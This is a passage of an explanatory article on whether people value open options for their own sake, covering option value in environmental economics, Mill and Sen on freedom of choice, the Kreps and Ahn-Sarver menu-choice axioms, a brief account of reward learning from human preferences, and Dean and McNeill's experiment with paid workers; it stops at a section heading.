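# Do people value open options for their own sake, and can feedback reveal it?

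## What an open option is worth, and the reasons people may want one

Option value is how much having an option available is worth to someone, beyond the value of the option they would commit to now. For example, a refundable air ticket costs more than a non-refundable one on the same flight, yet some travellers pay the extra. Economists have studied option value since the 1960s, at first in connection with parks and wild land that people might one day want to visit. Philosophers have argued for much longer that having a choice is good for a person whatever comes of it. A traveller might buy the refundable ticket because their plans could change or because they value having the choice, and a record of the purchase doesn't show which. This matters to anyone who tries to infer what people want from their choices, including developers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on human judgements.

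In economics, a menu, or choice set, is a set of options from which someone will later choose one, such as the dishes a restaurant offers.

### A diner and two dishes

A diner is booking a table for tomorrow and doesn't yet know whether they will want fish or meat, which are equally likely. The dish they end up wanting is worth 10 to them, and the other is worth 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, and so is one that serves only meat. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because the diner can wait until tomorrow to choose. The second dish adds 3, so the diner would pay up to 3 for it even if they took no pleasure in choosing.

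The figure depends on the odds. If the fish mood has probability *q*, the second dish adds 6 times the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. That comes to 3 at even odds and to 0.6 when the diner is 90 percent sure of wanting fish. It comes to zero when the diner is certain. A diner who knows that tomorrow is a fish day gets 10 from the fish restaurant and 10 from the restaurant with both dishes, so anyone in that position who still pays extra for the second dish has some further motive. A short formula keeps the two parts separate:

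menu value = expected value of the best available option + *b*

In symbols, V(M) = E[max u(x, s)] + b(M), where M is the menu, s is the mood, u(x, s) is the worth of dish x in mood s, and the maximum is taken over the dishes on the menu. The first term includes the instrumental value of choice, which is the part of a menu's value that comes from ending up with a better outcome. The bonus *b* includes the intrinsic value of choice, which is the value that remains when the outcome cannot improve. This bonus is zero for a menu with a single dish, and negative for someone who finds choosing a burden.

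Economists ordinarily set *b* to zero and rank menus by their best option alone, a rule they call indirect utility. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) defines a departure from this rule. A person who judges that menu A gives more freedom of choice than menu B reveals an intrinsic value of freedom of choice if they rank A higher overall even though B's best option is at least as good as A's. This includes cases where B's best option is strictly better. Suppose a third restaurant serves only lobster, which the diner values at 11 in any mood. If the diner knows that it is a fish day and still prefers the restaurant with fish and meat, they give up 11 for 10, so *b* must be larger than 1.

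### Option value in environmental economics

The term "option value" goes back to Weisbrod (1964), who argued in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* that some goods people consume individually also have features of a collective good, and that a subsidy may serve social welfare where private firms cannot supply them at a profit. For example, people who may never visit a park can still want it to stay open. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes Weisbrod's option value as the value people place on a good's future availability, beyond the expected value of consuming it, when they are unsure about demand or supply. Later research traced this extra value to risk aversion, the dislike of uncertainty itself, and found that it can be negative.

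Ten years later two papers put the idea on another footing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began from the complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probabilities as if it were certain. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, worked on the same problem. Arrow and Fisher named their quantity quasi-option value to keep it apart from Weisbrod's. Anthony Fisher later restated the argument in its simplest form, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it wild. Development is irreversible, and at the start of the next period the planner will learn what the wild land and the development are each worth. If the planner waits, the second period yields the expected value of the better use, E[max].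 A planner who ignores the coming information, and simply puts averages in place of the unknown benefits, credits waiting only with the use that has the better average, max[E]. The option value is the difference:

option value = E[max] − max[E]

This difference can never be negative, by a general result about averages called Jensen's inequality, and it does not depend on risk aversion. For the diner it is 10 − 7 = 3.

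Waiting has value here because the decision-maker will learn something and still be free to act on it. Fisher insists on both conditions. If the diner had to order today, the restaurant with two dishes would be worth 7, the same as a restaurant with one, because the extra dish would have no chance of being the better order. The prediction that uncertainty favours delay is safest for all-or-nothing decisions like Fisher's, and it does not always hold for investments that people can make in any amount.

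The terms in this field are easy to confuse. Writers on finance use "real option" for the value of postponing an irreversible investment, and Fisher shows that the standard two-period model of it has exactly the form E[max] − max[E]. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook for public officials, cites later work by Christian Traeger showing that real option value and quasi-option value are distinct but related in a definite way. Both differ from Weisbrod's option value, which the handbook defines as the difference between the most a person would pay now for future access and the average benefit they can expect from it.

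The handbook also has a forest example with invented figures. If the forest turns out to be valuable, preserving it for both periods yields 320, and preserving it first and then clearing it yields 140. If it turns out to be poor, preserving it for both periods yields only 60, and clearing it in the second still yields 140. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value before deciding whether to clear it gets 320 or 140, and so never does worse than one who commits to permanent preservation and gets 320 or 60.

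There is little evidence on how large such values are in practice. The OECD reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the compensation respondents wanted for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more exceeded 75 percent of their average willingness to pay. The sample is small, and the figure could reflect a dislike of commitment as well as the value of learning. The OECD handbook describes quasi-option value as only a reminder to decide rationally, not a separate component of the forest's value. It belongs wholly to the first term of the formula, so even a large quasi-option value is not evidence of a positive *b*.

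### Five motives for paying

The same arithmetic holds for a diner whose tastes are fixed but who is unsure which dish the kitchen will do well. Suppose the fish is fresh and the meat is poor on half of all days, and the reverse is true on the others. The better dish is worth 10 and the worse one 4. A menu with one dish is again worth 7 on average, and a menu with both is worth 10. This is uncertainty about the world, the usual case in Arrow and Fisher's tradition.

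Taste uncertainty is not knowing what one will prefer when the time comes to choose. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives the option value of natural assets from uncertainty about future preferences. Under certain conditions, the effect is the same as that of a lower discount rate, the rate at which an analyst marks down benefits for arriving later. The economist David Kreps had already shown in 1979 when a person's choices between menus look as if they came from taste uncertainty. The source of the doubt matters to someone who wants to help the diner, because a call to the kitchen settles the question about the fish, while the diner's mood may be unknowable until tomorrow.

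People may also want an open option because they expect to regret a wrong choice. A diner who books the fish restaurant and wakes up wanting meat gets 4 instead of a possible 10, and may also regret the booking. Regret theory, a formal account of choice under risk, counts that regret as a further loss. A diner who expects it might pay more than 3 for the second dish. But regret can also make a longer menu less attractive, because every dish the diner turns down might have been better.

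Some people pay to keep an option because they dislike losing things. A customer who always orders fish may object if a restaurant proposes to drop meat from its menu, even though they would have paid nothing to have it added. We can test for this motive by comparing the price people put on keeping an option with the price they put on gaining it. Valuing choice itself should raise both prices, while loss aversion should raise only the price of keeping the option.

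The remaining motive, valuing choice for its own sake, has the longest philosophical history. It may not account for everything the first term of the formula fails to explain. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, object that research on self-employment and on managers who refuse to delegate has often attributed whatever it could not explain to a taste for autonomy. Measurement errors in the other variables, or omitted variables, can produce the same unexplained remainder. The objection also applies to *b*. Someone who pays for a useless second dish may like having a choice, may hate to lose a dish, or may be less sure about the mood than they told the experimenter.

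### Having options, choosing, and changing one's mind

People who speak loosely of "freedom of choice" conflate the number of options a person has, whether that person does the choosing, and whether they can undo the choice afterwards. Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, notes that traditional methods of evaluation count only the outcome a person selects, and argues for also counting the process of choosing and the unchosen alternatives. The diner's figures show how far these things can vary independently.

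| Arrangement | Expected value of the meal |
| --- | --- |
| One dish on the menu | 7 |
| Two dishes; the diner orders tomorrow, in a known mood | 10 |
| Two dishes; the diner must order today | 7 |
| Two dishes; a waiter picks one at random | 7 |
| Two dishes; a waiter who can read the diner's mood picks | 10 |
| Two dishes; the diner orders today and can switch tomorrow for a fee of 2 | 9 |

Every arrangement below the top row has the same two dishes, but the value of the meal ranges from 7 to 10. An extra option improves the outcome only if whoever chooses knows enough at the time to use it.

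Choice autonomy means making a decision oneself instead of having someone or something else make it. Freundt and colleagues define a preference for it as a desire to decide for oneself even when doing so doesn't lead to a better result. They measure the instrumental benefit of choosing as the value of the option a person would pick minus the average value of what the delegate would pick. With the random waiter, this benefit is 10 − 7 = 3. With the waiter who reads moods, it is zero, so a diner who would pay to order personally instead must value the act of ordering. Freundt and colleagues call this extra value *d*. It resembles *b* and can also be negative, but it depends on whether the person makes the decision, even if the menu stays the same.

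Reversibility comes in degrees. Suppose the diner orders fish today and can switch tomorrow for a fee *k*. A diner in a meat mood gains 6 by switching, so switching is worthwhile whenever *k* is below 6, and the arrangement is then worth 7 + ½ × (6 − *k*). Free switching makes an early order as good as an open menu, and a fee of 6 or more makes it as bad as having one dish. Graham-Tomasi gives more general definitions. One decision preserves more options than another if the actions it leaves open next period include all those the other would leave open, however events turn out. One position is more flexible than another if a person can move from it to more new positions at any given cost. By the second definition, a right to change one's mind that costs too much to exercise adds no flexibility.

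### The case for valuing choice in itself

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, grow only with use. Someone who follows custom because it is custom gets no practice. Mill allowed that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept from harm, but asked what their comparative worth as a human being would then be. He also thought that a person with reasonable common sense and experience has reason to prefer their own way of living simply "because it is his own mode".

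Part of this argument is instrumental. If ordering dinner trains judgement, the diner gets a better outcome later, and an economist could include that gain in the first term of the formula by counting more than one meal. Mill's comparison between choosing a life and fitting a coat is also instrumental, because people differ in shape and each needs either a tailor or a whole warehouse to choose from. Only the remark about the guided life concerns *b*, because Mill grants that the outcome is good and still finds something missing.

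In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) criticized the practice of valuing a consumer's opportunities by the one bundle the consumer picks. By that measure, a consumer who lost every option except the chosen one would be exactly as well off as before. Sen separated two questions that economists often merge, whether the person is less free and whether the person is worse off. Removing the unchosen options plainly reduces the person's freedom, even though the choice stays the same. Whether it also makes the person worse off depends on whether freedom has intrinsic value.

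Sen gave two reasons for thinking that it may. The first is that choosing can itself be a valuable part of living. The second is that some acts depend on the alternatives available. People who fast and people who starve both go without food, but only someone who could have eaten can fast. Sen proposed writing x/S for choosing x from the set S, so that choosing fish from a menu of fish and meat differs from having fish as the only dish. The bonus *b* is then the difference in value between the two. Sen thought it largely a matter of form whether this value is written as a separate bonus or included in the value of x/S.

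The notation has a drawback. Economists usually require that someone who picks an option from a large menu also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Sen's newspaper reader breaks this rule by preferring *The Times* while other papers are on sale and turning against it once the government bans the rest. If the choices are described as x/S, the violation disappears, but only because, as Sen says, the rule then requires nothing. When outcomes are described finely enough, any payment for a useless option becomes a payment for a better outcome. A test for *b* therefore has to fix what counts as the outcome beforehand. The fasting example shows only that one particular alternative, a meal, gives the fast its meaning, and a second or fortieth meal would add nothing to it.

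G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, accused Sen of holding an "athletic" picture of the person, in which life has value only so far as people actively choose most of what happens in it. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) defends Sen against this charge. Sen's 1987 lecture claims only that choosing *may* be an important activity, and that the extent of choice has some value insofar as it is. This is consistent with a diner being glad to let a good waiter decide.

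### How an AI system learns from choices

Reward learning is the inference of a numerical score from human choices, ratings or behaviour, which developers then train an AI system to maximise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots and video games. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better or that they are equally good; if the person cannot compare them, the pair drops out of the data. A neural network gives each moment of a clip a score, based on what the system observed and did, and the sum of these is the clip's total, R. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

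P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two clips have equal totals, the formula predicts an even split. If one clip leads by 1, it predicts that people will pick that clip about 73 percent of the time, and if the lead is 3, about 95 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible under the formula. Meanwhile, a second network, which controls the system's behaviour, learns by trial and error to get the highest predicted score, and people compare clips of what it does next. Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of written answers and call the scoring network a preference model.

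## What choices between menus can reveal in theory

Since 1979 economists have studied how much people's choices between menus could reveal about their motives. An observer who sees only how a person ranks menus of plain items, such as dishes, may be unable to tell whether the person likes having more options or is uncertain about their future tastes. Observing richer kinds of choice helps distinguish the two, but requires further assumptions.

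### Kreps's axioms

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who picks a menu now and one item from it later. Write A ≽ B if the person finds menu A at least as good as menu B, A ≻ B if they find it strictly better, and A ~ B if they find the two equally good. A ∪ B is the menu that contains everything in A and everything in B. For a finite number of items, Kreps's axioms come to this:

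- The person can compare any two menus, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Extra items never hurt. If A contains everything in B, then A ≽ B.
- Items that add nothing to a menu also add nothing to a longer one. If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

Ranking menus by their best item alone requires a stronger condition, which *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) gives in a survey of the field: if A ≽ B, then A ~ A ∪ B. A diner who likes fish at least as much as meat gains nothing when meat is added to a fish menu. Kreps dropped this condition to allow for preference for flexibility, which is a strict preference for a combined menu over each of the smaller menus that make it up.

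A person satisfies the three axioms if and only if there is a finite list of subjective states, and a number u(x, s) for each item x in each state s, such that the person ranks menus by

V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

where the maximum runs over the items x in A, and the sum over all the states. A subjective state is one of the possible future tastes that the person acts as if they might have. The diner's fish mood and meat mood are examples. Kreps's formula is the first term of the menu-value formula, with the probability of each state folded into the numbers.

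The axioms rule out some preferences. If meat adds nothing to a menu with fish, then fish must be at least as good as meat in every mood, so meat can't become useful when lobster is added. Suppose a diner thinks a menu offers a real choice only if it has at least three dishes. This diner is indifferent between {fish} and {fish, meat} but prefers {fish, meat, lobster} to {fish, lobster}, which breaks the third axiom. A diner who finds long menus a burden breaks the second axiom, and so do people in a separate model by the economist Todd Sarver, where fear of regret may make them want fewer options.

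### Why a taste for options looks like uncertainty

Now take a person who simply counts. This person prefers whichever menu has more dishes and doesn't care what the dishes are. Give each dish its own subjective state, in which that dish is worth 1 and every other dish is worth 0. For any menu A, the best available value in the fish state is 1 if A contains fish and 0 if it doesn't, and the same goes for every other dish. The sum over states is therefore the number of dishes in A:

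V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s) = |A|

If the possible dishes are fish, meat and lobster, the menu {fish, meat} scores 1 in the fish state, 1 in the meat state and 0 in the lobster state, for a total of 2. Kreps's formula therefore describes someone who ranks menus by counting dishes as a person who expects to want exactly one dish tomorrow and has no idea which.

The same method can reproduce the effect of the bonus *b*. Suppose the diner who knows that tomorrow is a fish day puts an extra 1 on having a second dish, and so values {fish} at 10, {meat} at 4 and {fish, meat} at 11. An economist who assumes that options are valuable only because tastes are uncertain can match the ranking of these menus and the gaps between them with three states. In the first, fish is worth 10 and meat 4. In the second, fish is worth 1 and meat 0. In the third, fish is worth 0 and meat 1. Adding up the value of the best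 available dish in each state gives 11 for {fish}, 5 for {meat} and 12 for {fish, meat}. Each total is 1 higher than the diner's own value, so the ranking and the gaps are the same, and the economist can explain them without *b*.

The same is true of rules other than counting. Suppose a person strictly prefers every menu to any menu made by removing items from it, for whatever reason, such as pride, habit or a dislike of losing options. Then A ~ A ∪ B can hold only if A already contains everything in B, so the third axiom is satisfied automatically. Kreps writes that the person chooses *as if* uncertain about future tastes, and the theorem supports no stronger reading.

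The states aren't unique either. The original diner, with two equally likely moods, values the menus {fish}, {meat} and {fish, meat} at 7, 7 and 10, while the counter values them at 1, 1 and 2. Both rank the three menus in the same order, although they have different tastes in each state.

### Menus of lotteries

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini gave the observer more choices to study. Their menus contain lotteries, such as a 70 percent chance of fish and a 30 percent chance of meat. They also defined mixtures of menus. A half-and-half mixture of menus A and B contains every lottery that can be made by picking one item from each menu and giving each a probability of ½.

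Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, builds on a version of their axioms. Besides ordering menus and never minding extra items, the person must satisfy two conditions familiar from the theory of choice under risk. Continuity rules out sudden jumps: if A ≻ B ≻ C, mixing a small enough share of C into A leaves a menu that still beats B. Independence requires that mixing the same third menu C into both A and B, in the same proportion, preserves a strict preference between them. A person who satisfies all of this ranks menus by

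V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) max Uₛ(α)

where α runs over the lotteries in A, μ(s) is the probability of state s, and Uₛ is an ordinary expected utility, which averages the worth of the prizes by their chances. (With infinitely many states the sum becomes an integral.) The observer can now recover the set of possible future tastes uniquely, if each taste is a ranking of lotteries.

Ranking menus by their number of options violates these axioms. Suppose each lottery gives some chance of fish, and meat otherwise. Menu A offers chances of 0, 10 and 20 percent, and menu B offers 0 and 100 percent. Someone who counts options prefers A, which has three options to B's two. Now suppose each menu is mixed half-and-half with a menu C that is identical to A. The mixture of A and C has five different lotteries (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent), while the mixture of B and C has six (0, 5, 10, 50, 55 and 60 percent). The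 preference reverses, which violates independence. A coin toss between fish and meat shows the problem more simply. In any mood, the toss is worth the average of the two dishes, so it can never beat the better one, and adding it to {fish, meat} should add no value. Someone who counts options would still prefer the menu with the toss, because it has three options instead of two.

However, a rule close to counting does satisfy all of the axioms. A menu's score under this rule is the sum, over all dishes, of the highest chance of getting each dish that any lottery on the menu offers. The menu {fish, meat} scores 1 + 1 = 2, and adding a coin toss between them leaves the score at 2. A menu of fish and the coin toss scores 1 + ½ = 1.5. For menus of plain dishes, the score is exactly the number of dishes. The rule satisfies the axioms because a dish's probability is an expected utility in which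 that dish is worth 1 and the others nothing. Someone with no doubt about their tastes could rank menus this way because they want every dish to be available and care how surely they could get it. Choices between menus of lotteries can therefore be used to identify a person who counts trivial variations as new options, but not to distinguish an intrinsic taste for options from uncertainty about tastes.

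### Beliefs and intensities of taste

Even when someone values an option because they are uncertain what they will want later, the choices between menus that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini use as data also don't show whether the person thinks they will probably want it or would want it badly. These choices reveal only the product of the probability and the strength of the desire.

The original diner's moods are equally likely, but suppose a second diner expects the fish mood three days in four. On fish days the second diner values fish at 6⅔ and meat at 2⅔, and on meat days values meat at 20 and fish at 8. Getting the preferred dish rather than the other therefore matters three times as much to this diner on meat days as on fish days. For each dish in each mood, probability times value is the same for both diners. For fish on fish days, for example, ¾ × 6⅔ = ½ × 10 = 5. The two diners therefore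 put the same value on every menu, even though they will order fish at very different rates.

Sadowski separates the two by letting the menu depend on public news. In the paper's example, a retailer signs a supply contract today and will learn tomorrow whether demand is high or low, which only the retailer can see. Everyone will see an index of consumer confidence, so the contract can offer one menu of order sizes if confidence is high and another if it is low. Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely. The retailer is indifferent between a 10-point better chance of the large quantity when confidence is high and a 30-point better chance of it when confidence is low, and either improvement matters only if demand turns out high. Write *g* for the extra profit from the large quantity in that event. Then

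½ × P(high demand | high confidence) × 0.10 × *g* = ½ × P(high demand | low confidence) × 0.30 × *g*

The intensity *g* cancels, so high demand must be three times as likely under high confidence as under low. If a similar comparison shows that low demand is a third as likely under high confidence as under low, the probability of high demand must be ¾ under high confidence and ¼ under low. The observer can then use these probabilities to work out the intensities.

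The method needs news that shifts the odds of different tastes. Sadowski's condition is that whenever two menus are not interchangeable for a person, some piece of news makes them strictly prefer one to the other. A pure counter fails this condition because they prefer {fish, meat} to either dish alone, but no news makes them prefer {fish} to {meat}. Someone whose moods are unrelated to any public event also fails it, so an observer can't tell the two people apart by the failure. The cancellation also assumes that *g* is the same after good news as after bad. Sadowski proves that this assumption doesn't restrict the choices, so they can't test it. He also concedes that options a person doesn't end up choosing might generate utility.

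Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022), in *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, add choices about information to choices about menus. They require every preference for flexibility to stem from some fact about the world. If a person prefers {fish, meat} to each dish alone, there must be an event, such as the fish being fresh, that makes the meat superfluous when it occurs and the fish superfluous when it doesn't. Under this and their other axioms, the observer can identify exactly which facts the person expects to learn before choosing. A diner who worries that the fish may not be fresh meets the requirement, but one who simply likes having two dishes violates it, because they value the second dish whatever they learn. A diner whose mood doesn't depend on anything the observer can describe also violates it.

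### Paying for an option and then using it

All of these data stop at the restaurant door. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, follow the diner inside. Their observer sees how a person ranks menus and also how often the person picks each item from a given menu. Write λ(x, A) for the probability of picking x from A. They link the two kinds of choice with a pair of conditions:

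- If A ∪ {x} ≻ A, then λ(x, A ∪ {x}) > 0. An option that a person would pay to add must sometimes be chosen.
- If the person sometimes picks x from A ∪ {x}, and does so for a reason other than breaking a tie, then A ∪ {x} ≻ A.

To exclude ties, they require that the person still sometimes picks the new option after any slight change to it and to the rest of the menu. When a person's menu rankings and later choices each fit the standard models, both conditions hold if and only if a single set of states, probabilities and utilities explains both the rankings and the later choices. The frequencies of the later choices then give the probabilities. In the example of the two diners, each mood contributes 3 to the value of a second dish. If the diner orders fish on half of all nights, the right dish must be worth 3 / ½ = 6 more than the wrong one in both moods. If the diner orders fish on three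 nights in four, the right dish must be worth 3 / ¾ = 4 more on fish nights and 3 / ¼ = 12 more on meat nights.

The first condition in effect rules out intrinsic value. Under it, Ahn and Sarver write, "availability per se is not desirable". In their setting, it is equivalent to a principle they call consequentialism, under which two menus must be equally good if a person picks the same things equally often from both. The fish-day diner who pays 1 to have meat on the menu violates this principle, because they always order fish from both {fish} and {fish, meat} yet prefer the longer menu. They choose between menus as if they had a taste for meat, but they never order it. Ahn and Sarver suggest reading this pattern as a pure preference for freedom of choice, and leave its analysis to later work.

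This is the sharpest test the theory offers, but it can err in both directions. Someone who values options for their own sake can still pass it. A person who likes long menus, doesn't care which dish arrives and picks at random will eventually order everything, so on menus of plain dishes their choices look like those of a person with many equally likely moods. Bad forecasting can also make people fail the test when they have no intrinsic taste for options. As Ahn and Sarver note, a diner who insists on having salad available but always orders steak may have been wrong about their future taste for salad.

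Rare states cause another difficulty, because an observer can't confirm that a probability is zero. If a mood comes on 1 night in 100, there is a 5 percent chance that it won't occur in 300 nights. The size of the payment helps by showing how strong a rare taste would have to be. A diner who pays 1 a night for meat and wants it on 1 night in 100 must value it at 100 more than fish on that night. The more someone pays for an option and the less they use it, the more extreme the tastes needed to explain the payment, though no finite record rules such tastes out. The model can still describe real behaviour well, as *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis* (Dean and McNeill, 2014) found in a test with paid work.

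### Ranking menus by the freedom they give

Another group of economists started from freedom and asked which menu offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed axioms that look harmless:

- Menus with a single item offer equally little freedom: {x} ~ {y}.
- Two different items offer more freedom than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, for any z in neither menu.

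If the ranking is also transitive, it must depend only on the number of items. For example, {fish} and {meat} rank equally, and adding lobster to both gives {fish, lobster} ~ {meat, lobster}. The menus {lobster} and {pasta} also rank equally, and adding meat to both gives {meat, lobster} ~ {meat, pasta}. By transitivity, {fish, lobster} ~ {meat, pasta}, and the same steps work for menus of any size. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result a "naive principle". Kreps's formula produced the same ranking from one state per dish, so identical choices can be explained by the value of freedom or by uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues have since asked people directly which such rules they follow.

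Counting the options on a menu ignores what they are like. Sen objected that being forced to hop home on one leg leaves a person with less effective freedom than being forced to walk home normally, although each menu has only one option. Counting also treats nearly identical options as separate ones. Pattanaik and Xu later tried grouping similar options and counting the groups. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways of measuring how different the options on a menu are and found that each led to an impossibility result.

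Another repair counts an option as adding to freedom only if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would want it. This excludes any dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another available option in every respect. Sen's example is a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox. As Ryan observes, Kreps and writers on freedom can both use models with several possible preferences. Kreps derives the preferences from a person's choices and interprets them as future moods, while writers on freedom may take them as given and interpret them as the range of reasonable opinion.

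Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, builds on an older theorem by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. In the example, a person can buy insurance, skip it, or get it free. Reasonable people disagree about whether to buy or skip, but everyone should prefer free insurance to both. Gustafsson takes {buy, skip} to offer more valuable freedom than {buy}, and holds that adding options never makes that freedom less valuable. So {buy, skip, free} also offers more valuable freedom than {buy}. But options that everyone should reject in favor of another add nothing to the value of that freedom, so {free} offers freedom as valuable as {buy, skip, free} does. It follows that {free} offers more valuable freedom than {buy}, even though neither menu offers any choice.

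A ranking can avoid the contradiction only by dropping at least one of the conditions that produce it. The table scores the menus by three rules that each do this. For the last rule, suppose a cautious person values buying insurance at 6 and skipping it at 3, a thrifty person values buying it at 3 and skipping it at 6, and both value free insurance at 10.

| Rule | {buy} | {free} | {buy, skip} | {buy, skip, free} | What it gives up |
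| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count all options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Dominated options add nothing |
| Count options that a reasonable person might pick | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Extra options never reduce freedom's value |
| Add up the best available value for each reasonable taste (Kreps's formula) | 9 | 20 | 12 | 20 | All single-option menus are equal |

The philosopher Thomas Hurka would accept that even bad options can add value. Someone who chooses from ten options refuses nine, and he thinks being responsible for those refusals has value even if the refused options were bad. Gustafsson answers with an employee who may keep her salary or lower it to any smaller amount. She can refuse any number of pay cuts, but it is hard to see what good this does her. Jones and Sugden instead think the problem arises because people use "freedom of choice" to mean both being able to satisfy many reasonable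 preferences and having a significant decision to make. Free insurance helps people satisfy their preferences but removes a significant decision.

Gustafsson's argument is strong against anyone who accepts all of the conditions. It doesn't show that people lack an intrinsic taste for options, because a person can have that taste while following any of these rules. Hurka's view at least makes a distinctive prediction, that people will pay for dominated options.

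Gravel (1998), in *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, found a further difficulty in combining freedom with ordinary preference. Gravel considers people who care about both the item they get and the menu they got it from (x/S in Sen's notation), and who consider a menu freer than another if it contains all the other's items and more. If their preferences are transitive and consistent, in a sense Gravel defines, with a ranking of the items themselves, freedom can have no intrinsic importance.

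A small example shows how the two criteria conflict. If fish and lobster are equally good and meat is worse, the freedom criterion ranks {fish, meat} above {fish}. It can't rank {lobster} against either menu, because neither contains {lobster} or is contained in it. Those comparisons therefore depend on the best item in each menu, which gives {lobster} ~ {fish} and {lobster} ~ {fish, meat}. A transitive ranking would then have to make {fish} and {fish, meat} equal, contradicting the freedom criterion. Gravel's 1994 working paper shows that a weaker form of consistency is possible, in which strict preferences are transitive but indifference need not be.

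The formula with the bonus *b* is transitive, so it must violate at least one of these requirements. It assigns a number to the freedom of every menu, including menus with nothing in common. If a second dish is worth 1, {fish, meat} ranks above {lobster} as well as {fish}. This makes the ranking transitive but requires a measure of freedom, and the simplest candidate is the counting rule, with all its faults.

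### Unforeseen contingencies

Economists who attribute every preference for flexibility to uncertainty can answer any apparent case of intrinsic value by pointing out that people know they can't think of everything. A diner who pays to keep meat on the menu, but can't say when they would order it, may suspect that they will have a reason they haven't thought of yet.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini designed their model partly with such people in mind. They replaced an outside list of everything that could happen with the future tastes that a person's own choices reveal. They said they remained "agnostic" about whether the person truly fails to foresee anything. This reply also applies to the derivation of the counting rule. A state in which only meat is worth anything can stand for "some unknown event after which nothing but meat will do", and one such state for each dish gives the rule again.

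Ahn and Sarver's model does not fully support the reply. In their model, a completely unforeseen contingency is a taste that appears at the table but played no part in choosing the restaurant. Someone who fails to foresee a taste for meat values flexibility too little, because they place no value on having meat on the menu and then order it. Valuing options that never get used is the opposite error. Unforeseen contingencies can explain that error only if the person vaguely senses that their foresight is incomplete, and Ahn and Sarver set this partial kind of unforeseen contingency outside the scope of their paper.

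Experience should help tell the explanations apart. A diner who pays for more options in case something comes up has some reason to pay less after years in which nothing did, while someone who enjoys having the choice has no such reason. But steady payment doesn't prove an intrinsic taste, since a careful person keeps insuring a house that has never burned down. Ahn and Sarver point out that learning also makes the observer's task harder, because a person who discovers a new taste may rank menus differently afterwards.

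The reply is harder to defend for dominated options. It would have to assume that someone who pays to keep the car with the defective gearbox available expects they might want it later. One could still argue that they might, perhaps because thieves avoid such cars. Such explanations are much harder to invent for sums of money, since it is difficult to describe a situation in which a person would rather have four dollars than five.

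## Experiments in which people pay for larger menus

Dean and McNeill say they were the first to measure preference for flexibility experimentally and to compare the options people paid for with the ones they used. In 2013 and 2014 they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Each session lasted up to 15 minutes under one of three contracts. The Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, the High contract paid 40 cents for 50, and the Flex contract offered both targets. Under any contract, a worker could also stop early and earn nothing. Flex therefore combines the Low and High menus, and a worker might want it because they can't tell how tiresome the sums will feel next time.

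### A price on flexibility

Workers did one session under each contract, in random order. They then filled in price lists. Each list had eleven lines, and every line offered a choice between the same two contracts with a different side payment. On one line, for example, a worker chose between Flex and High plus 1 cent. Anyone who picked Flex there gave up a cent to have the low target available. The computer then drew one line at random, and the worker did a fourth session under the contract they had chosen on that line.

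The table shows how the 124 workers who passed Dean and McNeill's attention checks ranked the three contracts.

| Pattern of choices | Workers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strictly preferred Flex to both Low and High | 43 | 35% |
| Valued only one of the two targets | 40 | 32% |
| No strict preference between any contracts | 23 | 19% |
| Strictly preferred a contract with one target to Flex | 7 | 6% |
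| Rankings that contradicted each other | 11 | 9% |

Workers in the top row showed a preference for flexibility in the strict sense. If workers had picked at random among all the consistent rankings, about 17 percent would have been in that row. Dean and McNeill also asked about versions in which 15, 10 or 5 sums were enough to earn the 20 cents, and 48 percent of workers strictly preferred Flex in at least one version.

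On average, workers gave up 3.9 cents to add the 20-sum target to High, and 5.4 cents to add a low target of only five sums. Someone who cared only about the number of options would pay the same for either. The difference therefore suggests that workers cared about how useful the extra target was, though they may also have put some value on simply having it.

### Whether people used what they paid for

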